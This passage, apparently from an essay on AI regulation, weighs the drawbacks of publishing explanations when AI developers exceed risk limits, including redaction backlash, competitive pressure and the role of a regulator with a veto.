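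Publication also has drawbacks. A detailed account of how a model could help attackers might itself help them, so some of it would have to stay secret. NASA's heavy redactions to its heat-shield review made critics more suspicious, and AI companies could expect the same reaction. The regulator and the outside assessors would need the full version.

Public embarrassment may not outweigh competition, either. If every developer exceeds the limit and publishes a similar explanation, whoever signs one risks little embarrassment. A regulator with a veto could change that if it had enough expertise and independence to use it. The review would then be a gate again, based on a person's judgment instead of a numeric limit.
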